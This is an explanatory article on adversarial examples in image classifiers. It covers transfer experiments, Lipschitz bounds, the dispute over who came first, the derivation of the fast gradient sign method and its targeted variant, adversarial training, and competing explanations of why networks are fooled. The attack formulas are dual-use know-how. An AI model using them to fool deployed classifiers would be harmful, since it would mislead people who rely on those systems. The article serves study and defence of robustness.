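Because each training run starts from different random weights and produces a different network, the smallest image change that fools one network might fool only that network. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by giving the images made for each MNIST model to the other five.

Images made for the network with 200 units per layer caused 20.3% errors in the network with 100, while images made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors in the larger one. Both networks had classified all of these training images correctly before the change, and neither made any errors under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which distorted the images more than these changes did. Images made for the linear classifier with very strong weight decay fooled the two networks 47–48% of the time, but they had the largest distortion, 0.14.

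Some of the other figures mostly reflect ordinary errors rather than transfer. For example, the linear classifier with very strong weight decay misclassified 22.7% of the images made for the one with weak weight decay, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

All six models had learned from the same images, which might explain the shared errors. The researchers therefore split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three new networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had different numbers of units. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half. The attacks used the separate test images, of which each network normally misclassified about 2%.

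| Change to the test images | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
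| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer between the two halves of the training data was weak at the smallest distortion. Network C misclassified 5.9% of the images made to fool network A, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers amplified each change from about 0.06 to 0.1 without altering its direction, C's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of 0.1 still caused under 3% errors.

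The jump is probably large because a smallest-change attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary of the network it was made for. Another network's boundary may lie a little further in the same direction, so the amplified image crosses it but the original doesn't. Transfer was also much stronger between networks trained on the same half of the data. After amplification, examples made for A or B fooled the other almost every time. The researchers fairly summarize the table as showing that the examples stay hard for networks trained on different data but lose much of their effect. However, these were small networks on a simple dataset, and the paper gives no transfer figures for AlexNet.

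Because different networks made the same errors on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues thought the examples might be useful as training data. They kept a pool of them, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test images. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The improvement appeared only when the researchers also attacked the values passed between layers, and attacks on the higher layers seemed to help most.

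This was an early form of adversarial training. The researchers measured the network's accuracy on ordinary images but didn't report whether it had become harder to attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes the approach as impractical at the time, because every new example required an optimisation that took a lot of computation.

### How much can each layer amplify a change?

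To see how a small change to the input can become a large change in the output, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify it. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

- ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖, for every x and every δ

A deep network applies its layers in sequence, so if the first layer can at most double a change in its input and the second can at most triple it, together they can enlarge it at most sixfold. Multiplying the maximum factors of all the layers gives an upper bound on how much the whole network can enlarge a change.

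A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b). The max operation replaces negative values with zero, which never moves two points further apart, and the constant b cancels out because it is the same for both points. The layer can therefore increase the distance between two points by at most a factor of W's largest singular value, which standard software can compute. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters all over the image, and the researchers used a Fourier transform to find the value for these layers.

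The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. Even the first layer can therefore magnify a change. The product of the eight bounds is about 793,000, not counting the normalisation layers.

Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large upper bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, because the true amplification may be much lower, but a small one can prove that there are none within a certain distance. How small it must be depends on the network's lead, the gap between the correct logit and the next highest. A change δ can shrink the gap between two logits by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖, so for AlexNet a lead of 10 is safe against any change with an L2 norm below 10 / (√2 × 793,000), or about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness step is already a change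 of about 0.004, so the guarantee has no practical use for AlexNet.

The product overestimates the true constant mainly because it combines the worst cases of all the layers, which may not occur together. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives this mismatch between layers as one of two reasons for the gap between calculated and measured constants in networks such as AlexNet. The other is that the max operation and pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, tend to shrink distances.

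*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more basic objection. A Lipschitz constant is a global property, set by the steepest place anywhere in the input space, while an adversarial example depends on how the network behaves near one image. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis also leaves transfer unexplained.

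The layer-by-layer bound has remained useful as a route to robustness guarantees. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalizing each layer's bound during training, and others have since looked for tighter bounds. For example, Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, started from the layer-by-layer product and derived new bounds, focusing on the L1 and L∞ norms.

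### Who was first?

Many later papers treated this work as the beginning of the field, which they usually dated to 2014, when the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about adversarial machine learning. They point to the spam research of 2004 and 2005, a workshop on the subject at a major machine learning conference in 2007, and an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security that held its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio made the same argument under the heading "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!" in a keynote lecture in October 2025.

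They are clearly right about the age of the field. On the narrower question of who first used gradients to find adversarial examples, the evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues also came earlier. It used gradient steps, projection and surrogate models, and its targets included small neural networks. On the *Talks* page of his website, Biggio says that others rediscovered the idea independently "one year later". He is counting from one conference to the next, and the two papers were actually only months apart.

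Nothing suggests that Szegedy and colleagues borrowed the idea. Their 13 references all cover deep learning, computer vision and related methods, and none covers attacks on spam filters or malware detectors. The two research communities remained separate for some time. In November 2014, the slides from *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* suggested trying the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before.

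Much of *Intriguing properties* was also new. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues had attacked took only keyword counts from PDF files as input, and their one image experiment used a linear classifier. Szegedy and colleagues attacked large networks, among the best of their time, by changing photographs in ways that people could hardly see. The result therefore surprised people who had no interest in spam or malware.

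Credit for transfer is more evenly divided. Biggio and Roli claim the first demonstration of it, based on the surrogate models in the evasion paper, but each surrogate was the same type of classifier as its target. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between models of different designs, including linear and deep ones, and between networks trained on separate sets of images.

They also introduced the name "adversarial examples", although their experiments involved no adversary. Biggio and Roli now apply it to the altered spam messages of 2004 as well. In that broad sense, adversarial examples are older than 2013, but the usual date of 2013 is about right if the term means changes that people can hardly see and that fool a deep network.

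Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's seven authors, credited earlier work in his 2016 Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. His timeline credited Dalvi and colleagues with fooling spam filters in 2004, Biggio and colleagues with fooling neural networks in 2013, and his own group with fooling ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly that same year. NIST also credits Biggio's and Szegedy's groups with discovering the gradient method independently in 2013.

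Major conferences have since honored both groups. In 2022, the International Conference on Machine Learning gave its Test of Time award to the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). The committee called the paper one of the earliest and most influential on that subject. Two years later, ICLR (2024) made *Intriguing properties* the runner-up for its first Test of Time award, behind a paper on generative models. ICLR credited the paper with having "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks", a version of history that Biggio and Roli dispute.

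## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

The L-BFGS attack was too slow for large-scale use. In December 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all at Google, presented a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM computes a single input gradient and then moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, ε.

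### The best change to a linear score

The method comes from a problem that can be solved exactly, which is how far an attacker can raise a linear classifier's score under an L∞ budget of ε. The classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w1·δ1 + w2·δ2 + … + wn·δn.

The budget lets each δi take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can choose each one separately. If wi is positive, the best choice is δi = ε. If wi is negative, it is δi = −ε. Either way, that input adds ε·|wi| to the score. In total:

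- Best perturbation: δ = ε · sign(w), where sign gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero.
- Change in the score: ε · (|w1| + … + |wn|) = ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights.

(The paper prints the first formula without the ε, an evident slip.) An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses every sign.

An MNIST image has 784 input values. With an average weight size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.1, the score moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. In a two-class model whose score is the logarithm of the odds, a drop of that size lowers a probability from 88% to 13%. If all the weights have the same size and the sign of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the score typically moves by only ε · m · √n, or 0.14. The attack moves the score √784 = 28 times as far with the same budget. For a photograph with 268,203 input values,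 the same ratio is about 518.

The budget limits each pixel separately, so it stays the same as the number of pixels grows, while the total effect on the score increases. Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the L∞ norm with this in mind. Most image files store 8 bits per value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should also ignore differences that small, but a linear classifier with enough inputs can't, because their effects add up.

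### From a linear score to a network

A network's loss isn't a linear function of the image, but very close to a given image x it behaves almost like one. If g is the input gradient at x, then for small changes:

- L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g1·δ1 + … + gn·δn

This is the same problem as before, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best perturbation for the approximation is ε · sign(g). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give both an untargeted and a targeted version:

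- Untargeted: x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)), where y is the correct label.
- Targeted: x − ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, t)), where t is the label the attacker wants.

The symbol ∇x stands for the gradient with respect to the input. The signs differ because an untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen one. Neither formula includes the box constraint, so implementations normally clip the result to between 0 and 1.

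FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient component and ignores its size. With ε = 0.1, a gradient of (0.9, −0.002, 0) becomes a perturbation of (0.1, −0.1, 0), so the second pixel changes as much as the first even though it affects the loss far less. An L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing the second pixel by the full 0.1 doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

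For logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows, because the loss rises whenever the score moves towards the wrong class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, although the perturbation didn't look like either digit.

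For a deep network, the gradient at x accurately approximates the loss only near x, but FGSM relies on it for the whole step. Suppose that changing a certain pixel by d changes the loss by d − 5d². The slope at d = 0 is 1, so FGSM increases the pixel's value by ε. With ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05, the most that any change to this pixel can achieve. With ε = 0.3, FGSM overshoots the peak and the loss ends up 0.15 below its original value, so the larger budget makes the attack worse.

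### What one step costs

FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. L-BFGS repeats such passes many times for every value of its constant c. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which introduced another attack, timed both methods on a laptop and measured the L2 norm of each perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 norm.

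| Network | FGSM: time per image | L-BFGS: time per image | FGSM: size | L-BFGS: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10 ms | over 2 s | 39% | 12% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms | over 4 s | 100% | 25% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 ms | over 7 s | 13% | 3.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms | over 50 s | 12% | 2.4% |

FGSM was at least 140 times faster, but its perturbations were three to five times larger. Their size was measured in L2, which puts FGSM at some disadvantage because it is designed for L∞. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors also used a single ε for all the images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so FGSM changed many images more than necessary.

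### Pandas, digits and small photographs

The best-known FGSM example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled it correctly with 58% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99% confidence. On GoogLeNet's internal scale for pixel values, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

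The tests on whole datasets used much larger budgets.

| Model | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A change of 0.25 to an MNIST pixel is 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see. It is also about four times the average distortion that L-BFGS needed against the small MNIST networks of 2013. Goodfellow and his co-authors defended this budget by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes of this size, as human readers do. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because preprocessing gave the pixel values a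 standard deviation of about 0.5.

These results therefore show that computing one gradient is enough to ruin the accuracy of several kinds of model, not that FGSM finds tiny perturbations. The three researchers took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but others have disputed that explanation.

### Where a single step fails

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM raised the error rate of Inception v3 from about 22% to about 63–69%, and the error rate stayed in that range as the budget grew from 2 to 32 brightness steps. When they aimed the attack at the class that the network considered least likely, the network's accuracy rose from 27.2% at a budget of 8 to 29.5% at a budget of 16. FGSM can get weaker with a larger budget because it always uses the whole budget in a direction that it chose at the start. A good attack wouldn't get weaker,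 since an attacker allowed 16 steps could still use only 8.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors likewise noticed that on some datasets FGSM never fooled the network on every image, however large they made ε.

The problem is clearest in targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner's test favored FGSM. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class, and they counted a failure only if no ε worked. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tried every wrong class as a target and recorded the easiest and the hardest. For ImageNet, they instead reported results for an untargeted attack and for an attack targeting the least likely class.

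| Dataset | Easiest target, or untargeted | Random target | Hardest or least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Their own L∞ attack reached every random target on ImageNet with an average change of 0.006, so the adversarial examples existed and FGSM failed to find them. This is probably because, for a given image and target, changing ε only moves the result along one straight line. That line soon leaves the region of the correct class, which is enough for an untargeted attack. But with 1,000 classes, the line is unlikely to pass through the region of one particular class.

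The untargeted column shows 100%, while Kurakin's group measured 63–69% on the same type of network. The results probably differ because Carlini and Wagner picked the best ε for each image, while Kurakin's group applied the same ε to all of them. Apparently, the network misclassifies some images after a small step but classifies them correctly again after a larger one.

Carlini and Wagner remark that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. Goodfellow agreed in the 2019 guide to testing defences, which he wrote with Carlini and others, that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack" and should never be the only attack used in an evaluation.

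### The first practical adversarial training

Speed mattered most for adversarial training, which had been impractical with L-BFGS. With FGSM, a training program can make new examples at every step, against the weights as they stand at that moment. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* did this by replacing the usual loss with a mixture:

- α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)), y)

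The first term is the loss on the original image, and the second is the loss on its adversarial version with the same correct label. The researchers set α to 0.5, so both terms counted equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values.

They first tested whether adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images. It lowered a maxout network's error rate on the MNIST test set from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training, with an error rate of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five training runs with it. This was the best reported result for models that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically no different from the previous best of 0.79%.

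The benefit didn't carry over to larger problems. When Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples, its accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. That helps on a small dataset such as MNIST, but ImageNet networks make many errors even on their training images and gain little from more regularisation.

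The effect on robustness was much larger. The maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise didn't have this effect. The error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% when each training pixel was randomly moved up or down by ε, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and ε. As in the linear example, random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a hard case to learn from. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident when FGSM fooled it, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

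### What the 17.9% left untested

The 17.9% measures resistance to the attack used in training. The paper reports no test of the trained network with L-BFGS or with several gradient steps. Kurakin's group later found that ImageNet networks trained on one-step examples remained about as vulnerable as ordinary ones to attacks that take many small steps. They also found that training with a fixed ε made a network robust only at that ε, so they drew a new value at random for each image.

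The 2014 paper reports that images made to fool the original, undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from an attack with full access to the trained network's own gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise treating such a result as a warning, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse. The gap is small, but it suggests that the trained network's gradients had become a poorer guide to its weak points.

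FGSM also has a flaw as a training tool. Its formula uses the correct label, so the pattern it adds to an image carries information about that label, which a network can learn to use. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. After training on FGSM examples, their ImageNet network was much more accurate on FGSM images than on ordinary ones. They also found a mild form of the effect in the MNIST network from 2014, which at ε = 0.3 classified 79 of the 10,000 test images correctly only when the attack had used the true label. They recommended using the network's predicted label in the formula instead.

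### What FGSM is used for now

FGSM's main role in 2025 and 2026 is in fast adversarial training, which uses a single gradient step where stronger methods use several. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods, most of them built on FGSM, using the same network design and training schedule for each. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

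| Training method | Training time | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1,996 s | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| N-FGSM (adds random noise before the step) | 1,941 s | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| LIET (removes label information) | 2,605 s | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD), with averaged weights | 7,027 s | 82.4% | 50.5% |

The best single-step methods did nearly as well as training with PGD in well under half the time, since PGD takes several small steps per image. One of them, LIET, is an earlier method by Pan and Yao themselves, but NuAT, from another group, did just as well, with 50.1% in 2,937 seconds.

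The saving comes with a risk called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports that in one run of plain FGSM training, accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The network still resisted FGSM, and in a closer look at the same kind of collapse, accuracy on ordinary images rose. Normal monitoring during training would not have revealed the failure. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reproduced the collapse on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM still scores 37.3% in the table, probably because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on a separate set of images.

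A common remedy is to start the FGSM step from a random point near the image. *SORA* (2026) credits this idea to Wong and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that it can prevent the collapse. The method isn't fully reliable. Across Pan and Yao's three runs, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for LIET.

FGSM is also still used as a quick test, especially outside computer vision. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked AI agents to audit models that predict breast cancer diagnoses or deaths in intensive care. The agents had to write the code for each test from a written specification, and FGSM was the main gradient-based test, partly because it needs so little computation. Two of the three AI models completed all 18 of their audits correctly. But some of the clinical models had been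 trained on FGSM examples, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the attack used to train it is likely to overstate its robustness. The audit's other evasion test, which uses only the model's predicted labels, is a partial check on this problem.

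## Are networks fooled because they are too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues proposed low-probability "pockets" as an explanation in 2013, but only sketched the idea. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into an imaginary classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test, even though errors lie arbitrarily close to every number it classifies correctly.

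The comparison shows that a network can have near-perfect accuracy and still have errors everywhere, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such an odd function. The suggested reason was that deep networks are highly nonlinear. However, the experiments of 2013 had also fooled linear classifiers, whose flat boundaries cannot enclose pockets of error. Transfer also seems to require that two separately trained networks have pockets in the same places, which is hard to explain.

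### The case for linearity

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reversed the earlier explanation and argued that networks are fooled because they are too linear. Designers deliberately make them that way because nearly linear functions are easier to train. Rectified linear units, which output max(0, z), and maxout units consist of straight pieces. Sigmoid units flatten at both ends, but designers tune them to stay mostly in their steep, almost straight middle part. In a linear function of many inputs, tiny changes to the inputs add up, as in the calculation behind FGSM. To explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, the paper also assumes that models that generalise well on the same task must have learned similar weights, even from different training images. A perturbation that lines up with one model's weights then roughly lines up with another's.

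To test whether adversarial examples lie in fine pockets, the researchers moved an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and recorded the logits as ε changed. The logits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. Fine pockets would have made the label change repeatedly. However, the published plot covers only one MNIST image, and FGSM results on ImageNet suggest that some images return to the correct class after a larger step.

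A linear score also keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a nearly linear network should be confident about meaningless inputs. A maxout network trained on MNIST assigned a digit, with more than 50% confidence, to 98.35% of 10,000 images of random noise. An RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point, did so for none of them. FGSM could still make the RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper ones the researchers tried to train had high error even on the training images.

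"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested adversarial examples made against the maxout network on two other models. Among the examples that the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The gap supports the idea that the maxout network behaves much like a linear one. But random guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce only about 11% agreement, so the RBF network's 54.3% needs explaining too. The paper attributes it to the RBF network being partly linear itself. Another possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any model that misreads a 4 will tend to call it a 9. The paper concedes that linearity doesn't account for all the shared errors.

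The researchers also tested whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which should cancel out when many networks are averaged. They averaged twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples made against all twelve networks and 87.9% of examples made against just one. The networks therefore largely share the same weaknesses, but linearity isn't the only possible reason.

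### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin found a gap in the argument that many small changes add up. An image with 50 times as many pixels lets the attacker shift a linear score 50 times as far, but the score itself is also about 50 times as large, so the relative effect stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test images took perturbations with L2 norms of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

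This objection seems right, but part of the original argument still holds. The advantage of a well-aimed perturbation over random noise grows with the number of pixels. High dimension can therefore explain why random noise is so harmless by comparison, but not why the well-aimed perturbation can be so small.

They also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, which changes the correct answer. So a linear model with 10,000 inputs is not necessarily vulnerable.

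Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part, often called the data manifold, of the space of possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well on this manifold and still pass very close to the images if it tilts along a direction in which they hardly vary.

Suppose the first input, x1, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second, x2, stays within 0.001 of zero on real data. A classifier that uses only x1 as its score has its boundary at a distance of 1 from the typical example. If the score is instead x1 + 100·x2, the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size on real data, so the classifier still gets every answer right. But starting from (1, 0), lowering x2 by just over 0.01 now changes the answer. The added term has tilted the boundary and brought it about a hundred times closer without reducing accuracy.

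Overfitting can cause such tilts. When Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation of an SVM trained on images of 3s and 7s, the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 grew from about 4 degrees to about 83. The perturbations needed to fool it became smaller and began to look like noise, much like those that fool deep networks. Accuracy on new images was best at an intermediate level of regularisation and fell when the tilt was large.

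They proposed that something similar happens in deep networks, but they tested only linear models. Their remedy, stronger regularisation, worked only when they applied it directly to pixels. After a standard rescaling of the inputs, an SVM with an error rate of only 1.5% had a boundary so close to the data that any tiny change, even random noise, could push an input across it. Deep networks, by contrast, resist random noise well. Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that overfit different training images should have boundaries that tilt in different ways.

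*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to adversarial training and conjectured that this training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. That would explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the data manifold.

### Rare errors that are always nearby

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced images with a task whose geometry they knew exactly. The data are points on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors while staying on the sphere, so that the correct answer couldn't change. Starting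 from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

These errors lie on the data manifold, so the boundary's behaviour away from the data can't be the explanation here. The researchers instead proved a limit that applies to any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions:

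- The average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p) / √n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. Its errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single round cap at one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, and most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, and the cap reaches down to a height of 2.33 / √500, or about 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.1 from an error. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

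Three different network designs came close to this limit, so on this task the networks' errors were about as far away as their accuracy allowed. A simple network with squared units, which suits the task, made no errors on 20 million random points after training on one million, but it still had adversarial examples. More training data helped, and with 50 million points the network learned a perfect boundary. Gilmer and colleagues considered this consistent with a 2018 proof by Schmidt and others that greater robustness requires more data.

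*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. In high dimensions, if a class takes up enough of the space, nearly every point in it is close to its boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

Real images may not spread out enough for such theorems to matter much. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. For an ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of images, the distance to errors was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robustness than that network had, and adversarial training has achieved some of it without lowering the error rate on ordinary images.

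### Learning from images with the wrong labels

All of these accounts treat adversarial examples as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbations contain real information about the classes, in patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

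- A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average.
- It is robustly useful if y · f(x + δ) is still positive on average when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each image.

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features, such as the shape of an ear, over non-robust ones.

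Their main experiment tests whether these features exist:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network output that class.
3. Give the altered image the target class as its new label. A picture that still looks like a dog may now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these altered images and new labels only.
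5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

People would see the training set as mislabelled throughout, yet the new networks trained on it classified normal photographs far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations merely exploited oddities of the first network, the new networks would have learned to detect those oddities and been useless on normal photographs.

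| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the target depends on the original class, so every dog, for example, is labeled "cat". This makes the test harder because the visible shape of a dog now perfectly predicts the wrong label, and a network that relied on it would label every real dog a cat. A network that classifies real cats correctly must have learned what the perturbations added to the dogs.

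The researchers also tried to remove non-robust features from a dataset. For each original image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way, and gave the adjusted image the original's label. Ordinary training on these adjusted images produced a network with considerable robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends on the training data as well as the network's design.

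This leads to a more specific explanation of transfer than similar weights. Networks trained on the same kind of data find the same non-robust features, so an attack that alters such a feature fools all of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the altered images with fixed targets, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50, and trained five network designs on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

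### What the replies changed

*Distill* published several replies in August 2019, some with new experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether visible features had leaked into the altered images. With random targets, the visible content starts out unrelated to the new label, so the new network can learn from even a faint trace of the target class. A linear model that Goh trained on only the robust features of the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy, so visible features could explain part of the original 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that is the ImageNet result.) With fixed targets, the linear model scored 6.81%, below chance, so the 43.7% is the more trustworthy result.

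*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the perturbations weren't necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% accuracy. In another test, a network trained on MNIST digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network trained only on those pictures and labels read real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the second network learns from the first through its labels, a process known as distillation.

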